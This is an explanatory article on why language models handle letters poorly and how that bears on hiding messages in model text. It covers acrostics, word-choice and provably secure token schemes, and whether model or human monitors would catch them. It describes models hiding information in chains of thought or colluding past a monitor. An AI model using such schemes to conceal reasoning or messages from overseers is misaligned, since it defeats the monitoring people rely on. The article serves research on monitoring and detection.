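# Character-level skill and hidden messages in language model text

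## Tokens, letters and hidden messages

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary so that observers don't notice it. People have used invisible ink, knitting and the first letters of a poem's lines. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write ordinary text on almost any subject, and researchers have started to test whether the models can hide information in that text. The results matter to developers because they check on models partly by reading what the models write.

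Many of the simplest ways to hide a message in text use letters, which language models often handle poorly. A model that can summarise a long contract may still make mistakes when it has to spell a word, count its letters or say which letter comes fourth. This weakness may or may not protect whoever reads the text. It might make messages harder for a model to hide, but some methods don't rely on letters, and the reader is often another language model with the same weakness.

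### What a model receives in place of letters

Before a language model receives a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the average for English as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spaces and capitals can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can be three different tokens.

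Designers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters or bytes, joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is as big as the designers want. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as the typical size. Because the procedure follows frequency and ignores grammar, the splits can look arbitrary. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024: "measurement" is one token, while "girlfriend" is split into "girl" and "friend", and "organizing" into "organ" and "izing". The paper also explains why designers accept such splits. A model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting the next, and every prediction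 takes computation. The sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes six predictions in tokens and would take 25 in letters. If every word had its own token, the model would have too many candidates to consider at each prediction.

Researchers have built models that read single characters or bytes. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), these models consistently struggle to match token-based models in training efficiency and performance, so tokens remain the norm.

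The standard example of how tokenization hides letters is "strawberry". *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives a common split of the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". The tokenizer replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary, and the model looks up an embedding for each number, which is a long list of values learned in training. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains a b or two r's. When a space comes before the word, as in running text, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns all of "strawberry" into a single token, so one number represents ten letters. To count the r's, a model has to rely on stored knowledge of the spelling, much like a person who hears the word spoken and can't see the letters.

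People do spell words they have only heard, though, and a model can also store what the tokenizer does not show it. The arithmetic is easy. The number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the times it occurs in the word's tokens:

r in "strawberry" = r in "st" + r in "raw" + r in "berry" = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves the general version of this. It also points out that a vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Real models do contain something like the required information. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) could read a word's first and last letters from the internal states at the word's own tokens in all 16 models they examined. *CharBench* (2025), a set of letter-counting and letter-locating tests, casts doubt on the common view that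 tokens are the main reason models make mistakes on such tasks.

Tokens explain why letters are extra work for a model, but not how well a given model handles them. Character-level skill here means spelling, counting, locating or changing single letters correctly. This skill has improved. Barolo writes that "until recently" models could not count the r's in "strawberry". By November 2025 the most advanced models answered that question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they still make mistakes on slight variations, such as the word with an extra r.

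### Hiding that there is a message

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. An outsider who intercepts the scrambled message can't read it but can see that somebody is sending something secret. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* that a repressive government can recognise encrypted traffic and block it without reading it. Steganography hides the existence of the message. A sender can combine the two by encrypting a message and then hiding the scrambled version.

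The classic illustration is the Prisoners' Problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but a warden reads every one and will cut them off and punish them if anything looks suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in letters about the weather and the food. Bob must be able to decode the plan, and the letters must also look innocent, because the warden will act on suspicion alone, without deciphering anything.

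The roles are the same with language models, but the names differ. The model that hides the message is the encoder, the model that tries to recover it is the decoder, and the ordinary-looking text that passes between them is the cover text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the encoder receives a private message, a rule for encoding it, and an everyday job such as giving travel advice. Its response should do the job and carry the message. The decoder gets the response, the job and the rule. A monitor takes the warden's role. It can be a person, another model or a simple program, and it normally does not have the rule.

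The encoder and decoder can be the same model. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe the possibility that a model uses this text to leave itself information that a monitor cannot make out.

A few lines of code can count letters without error, so a model that can run code does not need character-level skill of its own. Weak character-level skill matters most when a model hides or recovers a message in its own text without running code or using other tools.

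### Letters or word choices

Schemes for hiding messages in text fall into two families, and they ask very different things of a model. A character-level scheme carries the message in letters or in the lengths of words. The best-known kind is the acrostic:

> Rain is likely by noon. Umbrellas are next to the door. Nobody should wait outside.

The first letters of the three sentences spell "run". To write this, the encoder has to open each sentence with a word that begins with the right letter, without making the weather report sound strange. The decoder has to read the first letter of each opening word. Other schemes in this family are harder. Tailor and colleagues describe texts in which a word with an odd number of letters stands for one value and a word with an even number for the other, so that eight words encode one letter of the message. The encoder must get the exact length of every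 word right, which is much harder than knowing that "rain" starts with an r, and one miscount damages the encoded letter.

A token-level scheme encodes the message in the choice among plausible words or tokens. Suppose two parties agree that "big" means stay and "large" means go. Then "The house has a large garden" means go, and "The house has a big garden" means stay. Neither party needs to know how "large" is spelled. One test for telling the families apart is whether a reader who could recognise words but not spell them would still get the message. Such a reader would get it from the garden sentences but not from the weather report.

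Yan and colleagues trace how language models have extended the old technique of hiding a message in the choice between synonyms. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and usually several candidates would read well. In the newer methods, the hidden message determines which of these candidates goes into the text. The receiver runs the same model on the same prompt, gets the same list of candidates, and sees which one the sender picked. This raises the capacity, the number of bits of hidden message that a stretch of text can carry, because nearly every token can carry part of the message, whereas only some words have usable synonyms.

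In the standard designs for these methods, a separate program reads the model's probabilities and chooses the tokens, so success is no evidence that a model could hide a message unaided. To do that, the model would have to steer its own word choice while it writes. Token-level schemes also have a technical fault unrelated to spelling. The same string of characters can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and if the receiver's tokenizer splits it differently from how the sender's model wrote it, the receiver recovers the wrong message. Yan and colleagues list this among the field's open engineering problems.

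### Five steps, and which of them need letters

Either kind of scheme takes five steps. The parties first agree on a scheme. The encoder turns the message into symbols, which may be letters, ones and zeros, or one of a few prearranged signals. It then places those symbols in natural text, called the cover text. The decoder reads the symbols off the cover text (extraction) and turns them back into the message (reconstruction).

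Tailor and colleagues put the later steps into a short formula. Call the message *m* and the transformation into symbols *T*, so that the encoder has to get *T(m)* into a text *x*. If *C* is the procedure for extracting symbols from a text, the recovered message is

*z* = *T*⁻¹(*C*(*x*))

The receiver extracts first, then reverses the transformation. The transmission works if *z* equals *m*. The table applies the five steps to the two examples above.

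| Step | Acrostic that spells "run" | Choice between "big" and "large" |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a scheme | No letters needed | No letters needed |
| Turn the message into symbols | Letters: spell "run" | None for a prearranged signal; letters if the message is free text in a letter-by-letter code |
| Place the symbols in natural text | Letters: find openings with r, u and n | No letters needed |
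| Extract the symbols | Letters: read off three initials | No letters needed |
| Reconstruct the message | Letters: join r, u and n into a word | None for a prearranged signal; letters if the message is free text in a letter-by-letter code |

Longer messages complicate the last column. Choosing between "big" and "large" takes no spelling, but it can distinguish only two messages. To send an arbitrary sentence, the parties need a longer series of choices and a code that maps the series to text, and common codes work letter by letter. The sender and receiver then both have to spell, even though the letters of the cover text carry no information. A model can make this easier by first writing out the message with spaces between the letters, which typically gives each letter its own token. However, if it does this in a chain of thought that somebody reads, it reveals the message.

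Agreeing on a scheme doesn't require working with letters, but it may be the hardest item on the list, because two models without a private channel have to arrive at the same rule without discussing it in front of the monitor. Experiments that give both sides the rule, such as the one by Tailor and colleagues, skip this step, so even a perfect score would not show whether models could agree on a rule themselves.

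Splitting the process up also guards against misreading test results. When a decoder returns the wrong message, an experimenter cannot tell from that alone whether the encoder placed the wrong letters or the decoder misread the right ones. A correct message can also be misleading. If a decoder extracts "meet at nine" with one letter damaged, it may repair the phrase by guessing, as a person reads past a typo, and return a message that the cover text does not strictly contain.

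### Three possible answers

Models' weakness with letters might limit their ability to hide messages. If so, models that spell badly would also hide messages badly, whichever scheme they used, and the two skills would improve together. Spelling tests are easy to run, so a developer could then treat a sudden improvement in them as an early warning that a model had become better at hiding messages.

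Alternatively, the weakness may limit only some schemes. A model might fail at acrostics and word lengths and still pass information through its choice of words. The division into steps gives some reason to expect this, since a token-level scheme can avoid letters altogether when the message is short and prearranged. Such a scheme could still be difficult, because an unaided model has to follow a rule about word choice through a whole text, and it could fail at that for reasons unrelated to spelling. If this answer is right, it would be a bad mistake for a developer to conclude from a failed acrostic test that a model could not hide messages.

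Language models' weakness with letters may help hidden messages get through, because monitors share it. Companies produce far more model output than people can read, so the monitor is often a language model too, and it also receives text as tokens. It might miss an acrostic that a human proofreader would spot. This helps the encoder only if the weakness affects the monitor more than the decoder, since a decoder that reads initials as badly as the monitor can't recover the message either. The decoder has the advantage of knowing the rule, so it can go straight to the right letters, while the monitor has to look for a pattern without being told there is one. The encoder and decoder may also be better models than the monitor, if whoever runs the monitoring has chosen a cheaper one.

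Anwar and colleagues offer a way to think about the first of those advantages. They compare the intended receiver with a trusted reader who does not have the scheme, and ask how much more useful the same text is to the receiver. If the two have similar ability, a difference points to hidden content. A monitor that is bad at letters also has a gap in skill, which a test of monitors has to separate from the gap caused by not having the scheme. A monitor that misses an acrostic because nobody told it to check initials needs better instructions. If it still misses the acrostic after being told, a different reader or a small program should do the checking.

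The last two answers can both be true, since a scheme may be hard for a model to write and even harder for another model to catch. The difference matters to people who rely on reading model output because it affects where they should focus their effort. Anwar and colleagues warn that mature steganographic abilities could undermine the monitoring of chains of thought altogether. If letters are the main route, much of the defence is easy, because a program can check initials and word lengths in every text a model produces, at least for the patterns somebody has thought of. A letter-counting program would not help against a message hidden in the choice between "big" and "large".

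## What theory says about the limit

A program that counts words might catch a message hidden in the choice between "big" and "large". Suppose a model normally writes "big" in 70% of the places where either word would fit, and "large" in the other 30%. If the model then uses the two words to signal "stay" and "go", and sends each signal equally often, both shares move to 50%. Each sentence still looks innocent on its own, but in a hundred such sentences the program would find about 50 uses of "big" instead of the usual 70 or so.

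### Perfect security

Christian Cachin turned this kind of comparison into a definition of security in 1998. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) builds on it. In Cachin's model, the monitor knows how likely every possible text is when there is no message. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the monitor reads the texts without altering them. A scheme is perfectly secure if every text is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one, so the monitor can't do better than guess, however many texts it collects.

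The usual measure of how far a scheme falls short is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write P(x) for the probability of a text x when there is no message, and Q(x) for its probability when there is one. The divergence is

*D* = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

and it equals zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the garden scheme it is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits for each use of the word pair. Many researchers accept a weaker standard, computational security. A difference may then exist, but no program could exploit it in a feasible amount of time without the key.

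### Couplings

The sender can repair the garden scheme by sometimes writing "big" when the signal is "go". To begin with, the sender encrypts the message, which turns it into a string of zeros and ones that looks like a series of coin tosses. Zero and one are now equally likely, whatever the message was. The sender then picks the word with the probabilities in this table:

| Encrypted bit | "big" | "large" | Total |
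|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

When the bit is 0, the sender always writes "big". When the bit is 1, the sender writes "large" 60% of the time and "big" 40% of the time. The bottom row shows that "big" appears in 70% of texts and "large" in 30%, the same as for a model that isn't hiding a message.

A table like this is a coupling of two distributions. It gives a probability to every pair of outcomes so that the row totals reproduce one distribution and the column totals reproduce the other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the encrypted messages and ordinary text. This follows because any procedure for hiding messages fills in such a table, where each cell is the probability of an encrypted message times the probability that the procedure turns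 it into a particular text. The row totals always match the probabilities of the encrypted messages. The column totals are the probabilities of the texts the procedure produces, and perfect security means that these match the probabilities of ordinary text.

In this example, making the message undetectable reduces the information each word conveys. A receiver who reads "large" knows that the bit was 1, but a receiver who reads "big" knows only that there is a 71% chance it was 0. On average the word conveys about 0.4 bits, compared with a full bit in the detectable version, so the sender has to spread each bit over several word choices until the receiver has no doubt about it.

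Some couplings do worse. If the sender ignored the bit and wrote "big" 70% of the time regardless, the totals would still be right, but the text would carry no information about the bit. The best coupling has the lowest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The information that gets through equals the entropy of the encrypted message plus the entropy of the text, minus the entropy of the two together. The message's entropy is fixed, and perfect security fixes the text's entropy, so the sender can get more information through only by making the combination more predictable. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use approximations that come within one bit of it.

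The method was tested on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and on two other models, one that generates speech and one that generates small images. In every case the measured divergence was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. Sound samples and pixels have no spelling, but the method worked on them as it did on text because its only input from the model is a list of probabilities.

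### How much a token can carry

Those probabilities also determine the capacity of a token-level scheme. Think of the hidden message as one entry in a long list of possible messages. Every token that the receiver reads narrows the list. In the scheme of Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, a token that had probability ½ leaves half of the list, which is worth one bit, and a token that had probability ⅛ leaves an eighth of it, which is worth three. The average over all candidates is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

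*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose that four tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Then

*H* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits per token

Encoding one random letter out of 26 takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so encoding twelve takes about 56 bits. If every position in the text offered the same four probabilities, the message would need about 32 tokens, or roughly 24 English words. An acrostic using the first letter of each sentence would need twelve sentences.

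The formula contains no term for spelling, so it gives the same result whether the four candidates are "big", "large", "wide" and "huge" or four punctuation marks. Yan and colleagues treat systems that write one character at a time as a separate family, but the formula covers those too, with characters in place of tokens.

An acrostic wastes most of the information a text can carry. The tokens of a text determine its letters, so a reader who looks only at certain letters can't receive more information than the choice of tokens conveyed, and usually receives far less. A sentence of twelve words has about 16 tokens. At 1.75 bits each, they could carry 28 bits, but the acrostic's one letter uses only 4.7. A plain acrostic of random letters also isn't perfectly secure. About one sentence in nine would start with q, x or z, and a program that counted initial letters would soon detect this.

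Practical schemes come close to the theoretical capacity. Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages in 1,000 GPT-2 texts, averaging 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the available entropy, with zero divergence. At that rate, twelve random letters fit into ten tokens. The method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 71% of the entropy in the same comparison. Capacity was this high partly because the experimenters sampled from GPT-2's entire vocabulary without adjusting its probabilities. Capacity shrinks wherever the next token is easy to predict. If "coli" is almost certain to come next in a sentence about bacteria, that token can carry almost no hidden information.

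These results assume conditions that real channels may not meet. If the monitor rewords each text before passing it on, the sender can no longer hide a message in the choice of synonyms, only in the choice of meaning. The sender and receiver also need the same probabilities, but Yan and colleagues report that commercially hosted models can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. They also object to using a language model's ordinary output as the standard of comparison, because a text that is indistinguishable from it can still look odd to people who expect a human author. This objection is weaker when the author is openly a language model and the monitor expects model text.

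### Who does the computing

A separate program, not GPT-2, hid the messages in these experiments by picking the tokens. Besides the model's probabilities, the program in Yan and Murawaki's scheme needs a shared key and the length of the message, which the sender and receiver must agree on beforehand. Yan and Murawaki used a high-precision number format because ordinary rounding could make the receiver extract the wrong message.

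An unaided model is in a much worse position than such a program. Normally, the model only produces probabilities for the next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to them. To put a message into the text by itself, the model would have to work out internally which token would encode the message and give that token nearly all of the probability. A developer who can see the probabilities might notice that they are unusually lopsided at points where several words would do.

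*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists what a model would need in order to do the program's work. The paper distinguishes three kinds of steganography. Covertext modification changes a text according to some rule and relies on the monitor not noticing. Complexity-theoretic steganography aims for computational security, and information-theoretic steganography aims for perfect security.

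| Capability | Covertext modification | Complexity-theoretic | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling: drawing tokens from its own probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypting with a shared key, or generating pseudo-random numbers | No | Yes | No |
| Logit simulation: working out its own next-token probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Storing one-time pads: memorising long strings of random bits that both sides share | No | No | Yes |
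| Computing a minimum entropy coupling, at least approximately | No | No | Yes |

A model could name every letter of every word correctly and still lack all five capabilities. Logit simulation may be the hardest. Motwani and colleagues expect that a model would have to reproduce about 90% of its own next-token distribution, or around 1,000 words, at every step of the text. It would then have to compute a coupling from those probabilities. In their tests, GPT-4 could compute couplings for distributions with up to about ten outcomes, but it found the minimum entropy coupling only for those with two. A model that can run code avoids most of the arithmetic, but it still needs the probabilities.

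The column for covertext modification has no "Yes" in it because the table leaves out the skills these schemes require. The column includes acrostics and the plain version of the choice between "big" and "large". An acrostic requires spelling, and choosing between "big" and "large" requires consistently following a rule about words. These schemes would be the easiest for an unaided model to carry out, but they are also the ones without any guarantee against detection. Character-level skill therefore matters only in this column, and only for schemes that use letters.

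A monitor can miss a message even when the scheme has no security guarantee. The plain garden scheme, unlike the repaired one, isn't perfectly secure, but to detect its messages a monitor has to know that these two words matter and how often the model would normally use each. It also needs enough texts, because a single "large" could just as well appear in ordinary output.

A theoretical argument suggests that the more demanding capabilities are possible in principle. Motwani and colleagues prove that a model can make random-looking choices without external randomness if its inputs are sufficiently unique. The early layers of the network would compute a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input into a number nobody can predict in practice, and the later layers would use that number to pick an outcome with the right probability. The proof requires only a large enough network,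 and it gives no reason to expect that training would ever produce one that works this way.

### When every letter has to be right

For character-level schemes, poor spelling does set a limit, and a simple model shows how steep it is. Let *p* be the probability that a single letter survives the whole trip, so that the encoder places the right letter and the decoder reads it correctly. If mistakes strike the letters independently of each other, a message of *L* letters arrives intact with probability

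*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*L*

A twelve-letter message arrives intact 54% of the time at 95% accuracy per letter, and 89% of the time at 99% accuracy. Schemes that use several words for each letter create more chances for error. The word-length code that Tailor and colleagues describe uses eight words per letter, so a twelve-letter message depends on 96 correct word lengths.

| Accuracy per symbol | Acrostic, 12 symbols | Word lengths, 96 symbols |
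|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 54% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 89% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The accuracy in the table is the combined accuracy of the encoder and the decoder. If each gets 95% of the letters right, only about 90% of the letters are transmitted correctly, and fewer than three in ten acrostics are recovered without error.

The steepness affects how developers should read test results. When a model's accuracy on single letters improves from 90% to 99%, its success rate on twelve-letter acrostics more than triples. With word lengths, the same improvement takes it from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than one time in three. An experimenter who scores only complete messages could mistake gradual improvement in the underlying skill for a sudden new ability.

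Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification, since real mistakes probably cluster around words that are harder to spell. If some messages are easy and others hard, more messages arrive intact than the formula predicts from the average accuracy. The decoder may also repair a damaged phrase by guessing, although that doesn't help with random letters.

The encoder and decoder can also improve accuracy by using a longer text. If the encoder sends each letter three times and the decoder takes the majority, a per-letter accuracy of 95% rises to 99.3%, and a twelve-letter message arrives intact 92% of the time. The acrostic then needs 36 sentences. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake on a letter every time. Moderate spelling skill therefore limits how much a model can hide in a text of reasonable length, but a short message may still get through.

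### How letters return in token-level schemes

A token-level scheme can still fail because the same letters can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the receiver's tokenizer may not split them as the sender's model did. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of a sender whose model writes "no" and then "body", which the receiver's tokenizer reads as the single token "nobody". The receiver then looks up the wrong choice. The two sides also no longer agree on the preceding tokens, so the rest of the message may be lost as well.

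Yan and Murawaki measured how often this happens in texts from three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They generated 1,000 texts for each model and length, in English with Llama-2, in Japanese with Swallow and in Chinese with Qwen2.5. Mismatches affected fewer than 0.6% of tokens in every setting, but a text has many tokens:

| Length of text | Llama-2 (English) | Swallow (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
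|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 tokens | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 tokens | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

The figures are the shares of texts with at least one mismatch, so they grow with length for the same reason that long acrostics fail. If each token had an independent 0.2% chance of a mismatch, 55% of 400-token texts would contain one, close to the figure for Llama-2. When Yan and Murawaki hid 128-bit messages without any remedy for mismatches, the receiver failed to extract about 10% of them with Llama-2, 7% with Qwen2.5 and 5% with Swallow.

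Nozaki and Murawaki (2022), in *Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography*, showed that earlier methods were flawed when the model's tokens were pieces of words. Their remedy removes candidate tokens that could cause confusion, such as a token whose characters also begin another candidate. Yan and Murawaki's later, more selective remedy joins each candidate to the text so far at every step, runs the tokenizer on the result, and discards the candidate if the tokens come out differently. Both remedies let the receiver extract every message correctly, but they also change the model's probabilities, so the scheme is no longer perfectly secure.

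Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*, found a way to leave the probabilities unchanged. They group tokens that could be confused with each other. The message determines the group, and random numbers that both sides derive from the key determine the token within it. This works well unless almost all tokens end up in one group, which leaves no choice of group to encode the message. That can happen because a bare space is a token in many vocabularies and nearly every English word token begins with a space. A more recent method, *ReTokSync* (2026), lets the program write normally, tracks what the receiver's tokenizer would produce, and intervenes only when the two token sequences differ. It leaves the probabilities intact but doesn't guarantee that every message arrives without error.

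In August 2026, Yan and colleagues still described combining unchanged probabilities, guaranteed extraction and low computing requirements as an open problem. That November, Jiang's *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* showed how to combine them and proved what a scheme must give up to do so. Suppose the next token could be "week" or "weekend". If the sender picks "week", the following token could still be "end", so the receiver can't be sure from the text alone where the sender's token stopped. In Jiang's scheme, the shared key determines whether a token ends at "week" or goes on, and the message controls only the remaining choices.

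The scheme loses some of the available entropy at every step, even though at most 8 in 1,000 tokens in Jiang's texts came back differently from the tokenizer. In one example, the model had only a 2 in 100,000 chance of writing "week" followed by "end". The scheme still gives up 0.36 of the 3.48 bits available at that position, because it must settle where the token ends before the rest of the text exists. Across English, Chinese and Japanese, the loss was 7.0% to 9.0% of the entropy. Jiang proves that no scheme can lose less if it leaves the probabilities unchanged, works without error for every model, and runs the model only on the tokens the sender actually wrote. The receiver recovered the message from all 1,800 texts in the main comparison. The method of Qi and colleagues, applied to the full vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, could use only 14.2% of the entropy.

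For a program, the letters in token-level schemes therefore reduce the capacity by less than a tenth. In the example with 1.75 bits per token, the twelve random letters would need about 35 tokens instead of 32.

How much this problem affects an unaided model depends on whether it encodes the message in its choice of words or of tokens. If it chooses between whole words, the problem hardly arises, because "large" is the same word to the decoder however the tokenizer splits it. If it encoded in every token, the sender might write "no" and "body" as two tokens, and the decoding model would receive "nobody" as one, with no sign of the split. To consider that possibility, the decoder would need the information that "no" and "body" together spell "nobody", which its tokens don't show.

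## Tests of spelling, counting and locating letters

A model can recognise "no" followed by "body" as "nobody" only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled. Researchers test for this with questions that have one right answer, such as how many times "s" occurs in "mississippi". A short program can produce thousands of these questions and mark the answers.

The questions cover several skills, and a hidden-message scheme needs them at different steps:

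| Skill | Step that needs it |
|---|---|
| Spelling a word | Turning a message into letters |
| Joining letters into a word | Reconstructing a message from letters |
| Naming or locating a letter in a word | Placing and extracting the letters of an acrostic |
| Counting all the letters of a word | Placing and extracting symbols in a word-length code |
| Finding a letter by its position in a long text | Extracting symbols from fixed positions |
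| Applying a cipher or an encoding | Turning a message into symbols and back |

### Spelling a word and changing it

Models that can spell a word may still be bad at using the spelling. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked Google's 2024 model Gemma2-9B to spell 814 English words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens. The model spelled 97.4% of them correctly, although its input contained none of their letters.

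The same model did badly when asked whether a word contained a certain letter. It often answered yes when the letter was absent, and for some letters the wrong yeses outnumbered the right ones by more than ten to one. That ratio makes the model look worse than it is, because rare letters are absent from most words. If a letter occurs in 1% of words, a model that wrongly says yes for 10% of the other words gives about ten wrong yeses for each right one. Still, some of the errors are strange. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, went through "hello" letter by letter, correctly noted that none was an a, and then concluded that a was the fifth letter.

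Xiong and colleagues also had models edit the 1,000 most common English words by deleting a letter, inserting a letter after an existing one, or replacing one letter with another. In one condition, the model saw a worked example and answered directly. In the other, it first spelled the word with spaces between the letters, then changed the letters and rejoined them.

| Model and method | Delete | Insert | Replace |
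|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 87.5% | 15.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-3.5, spelled out | 94.8% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, direct | 46.3% | 6.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, spelled out | 76.9% | 51.0% | 69.4% |

Spelling a word out helps because each letter then gets its own token, but joining the letters back into a word is hard. When Xiong and colleagues tested each stage without giving the models examples, accuracy was 99.3% for spelling, 89.6% for changing the letters and 63.6% for joining them. Models tended to "correct" the result to a familiar word, for example writing "movies" instead of "moviesq".

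This tendency affects the last step of hidden communication, where the decoder turns extracted letters back into a message. It does no harm to ordinary words, but it can destroy the message if the letters spell a password.

Models still have difficulty with letters when given better information about them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes an experiment that added the spelling of each token to its embedding. Counting improved by 14.8% and locating letters by 5.9%, but the models still could not reverse a word. When asked to reverse "wheat", they wrote "wheat" instead of "taehw". Reversing a word takes a sequence of operations on its letters, which the models had not learned to carry out.

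### Counting and locating a letter

*CharBench*, the largest of these tests, covers seven models, most of them from 2024. Its questions draw on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, sampled evenly by length. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. The four tasks were to count how often a letter occurs, count the different letters in a word, give the position of a letter's first occurrence, and give the position of its last.

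| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Locate first | Locate last | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 66% | 65% | 63% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 57% | 58% | 39% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81% | 45% | 54% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 47% | 43% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79% | 52% | 29% | 21% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 43% | 34% | 21% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 35% |
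| Average | 77% | 48% | 44% | 32% | 50% |

The "strawberry" question, which language models famously got wrong, belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. Scores on this task may also overstate how well models count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model can often be right by answering "one" without counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave nearly the same answer every time, usually "1", while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the possible counts. In *CharBench*, models tended to undercount, and accuracy fell as the true number rose, which fits the explanation that models often answer "one" without counting.

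Locating letters matters more for acrostics, and the way the tokenizer splits a word does affect this skill. *CharBench* measures how the correctness of each model's answers correlates with properties of the words, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correlation. GPT-4o made more mistakes when the letter was in a longer token. Of the properties tested, this token's length had the strongest correlation with correctness, at −0.25 for finding a letter's first occurrence and −0.26 for finding its last.

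A likely reason is that the start of a token gives the model a fixed position to count from. GPT-4o can locate the f in "girlfriend" using only the length of the first token, "girl", which has four letters. "Measurement" is a single token, so locating the u requires the order of the letters inside it. The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to accuracy on either locating task. The correlations with token length were modest, so most of the variation in accuracy has other causes.

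GPT-4o's 65% accuracy would be far too low for a scheme that hid letters in the middle of words, because it would get twelve letters in a row right less than 1% of the time. Acrostics are easier because they use only initials. Across the seven models, accuracy on first occurrences was higher when the letter was near the start of the word, although some of this may come from guessing. When asked for the last occurrence, several weaker models did better if the letter was near the end, as they would if they guessed a late position. Position made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy in either case.

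*CharBench* tests whether a model can find the position of a given letter, whereas decoding an acrostic requires identifying the letter at a known position. A model could be better at one task than the other.

### The length of a word

A word-length code requires the encoder and decoder to know exactly how many letters each word has. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill and five others in eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each English word, the length test also included a random string with the same number of letters. The models saw zero, one or four examples before each question.

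These are the scores for stating the length of a string after four examples:

| Model | Reasoning | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Off | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 91.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Off | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | On | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | On | 94.5% | 100% |

In the Qwen3.5 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accuracy on words and random strings combined rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

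Random strings such as "xqfb" tend to be easier for models than English words of the same length. Larni and colleagues compared the two 197 times, across models, tasks and numbers of examples. Of the 25 statistically significant differences, 23 favoured the random strings. They attribute this to the tokenizer, which has no long tokens for meaningless strings. It cuts them into pieces of about 1.9 characters on average, compared with 3.2 for English words, so the individual letters are less hidden.

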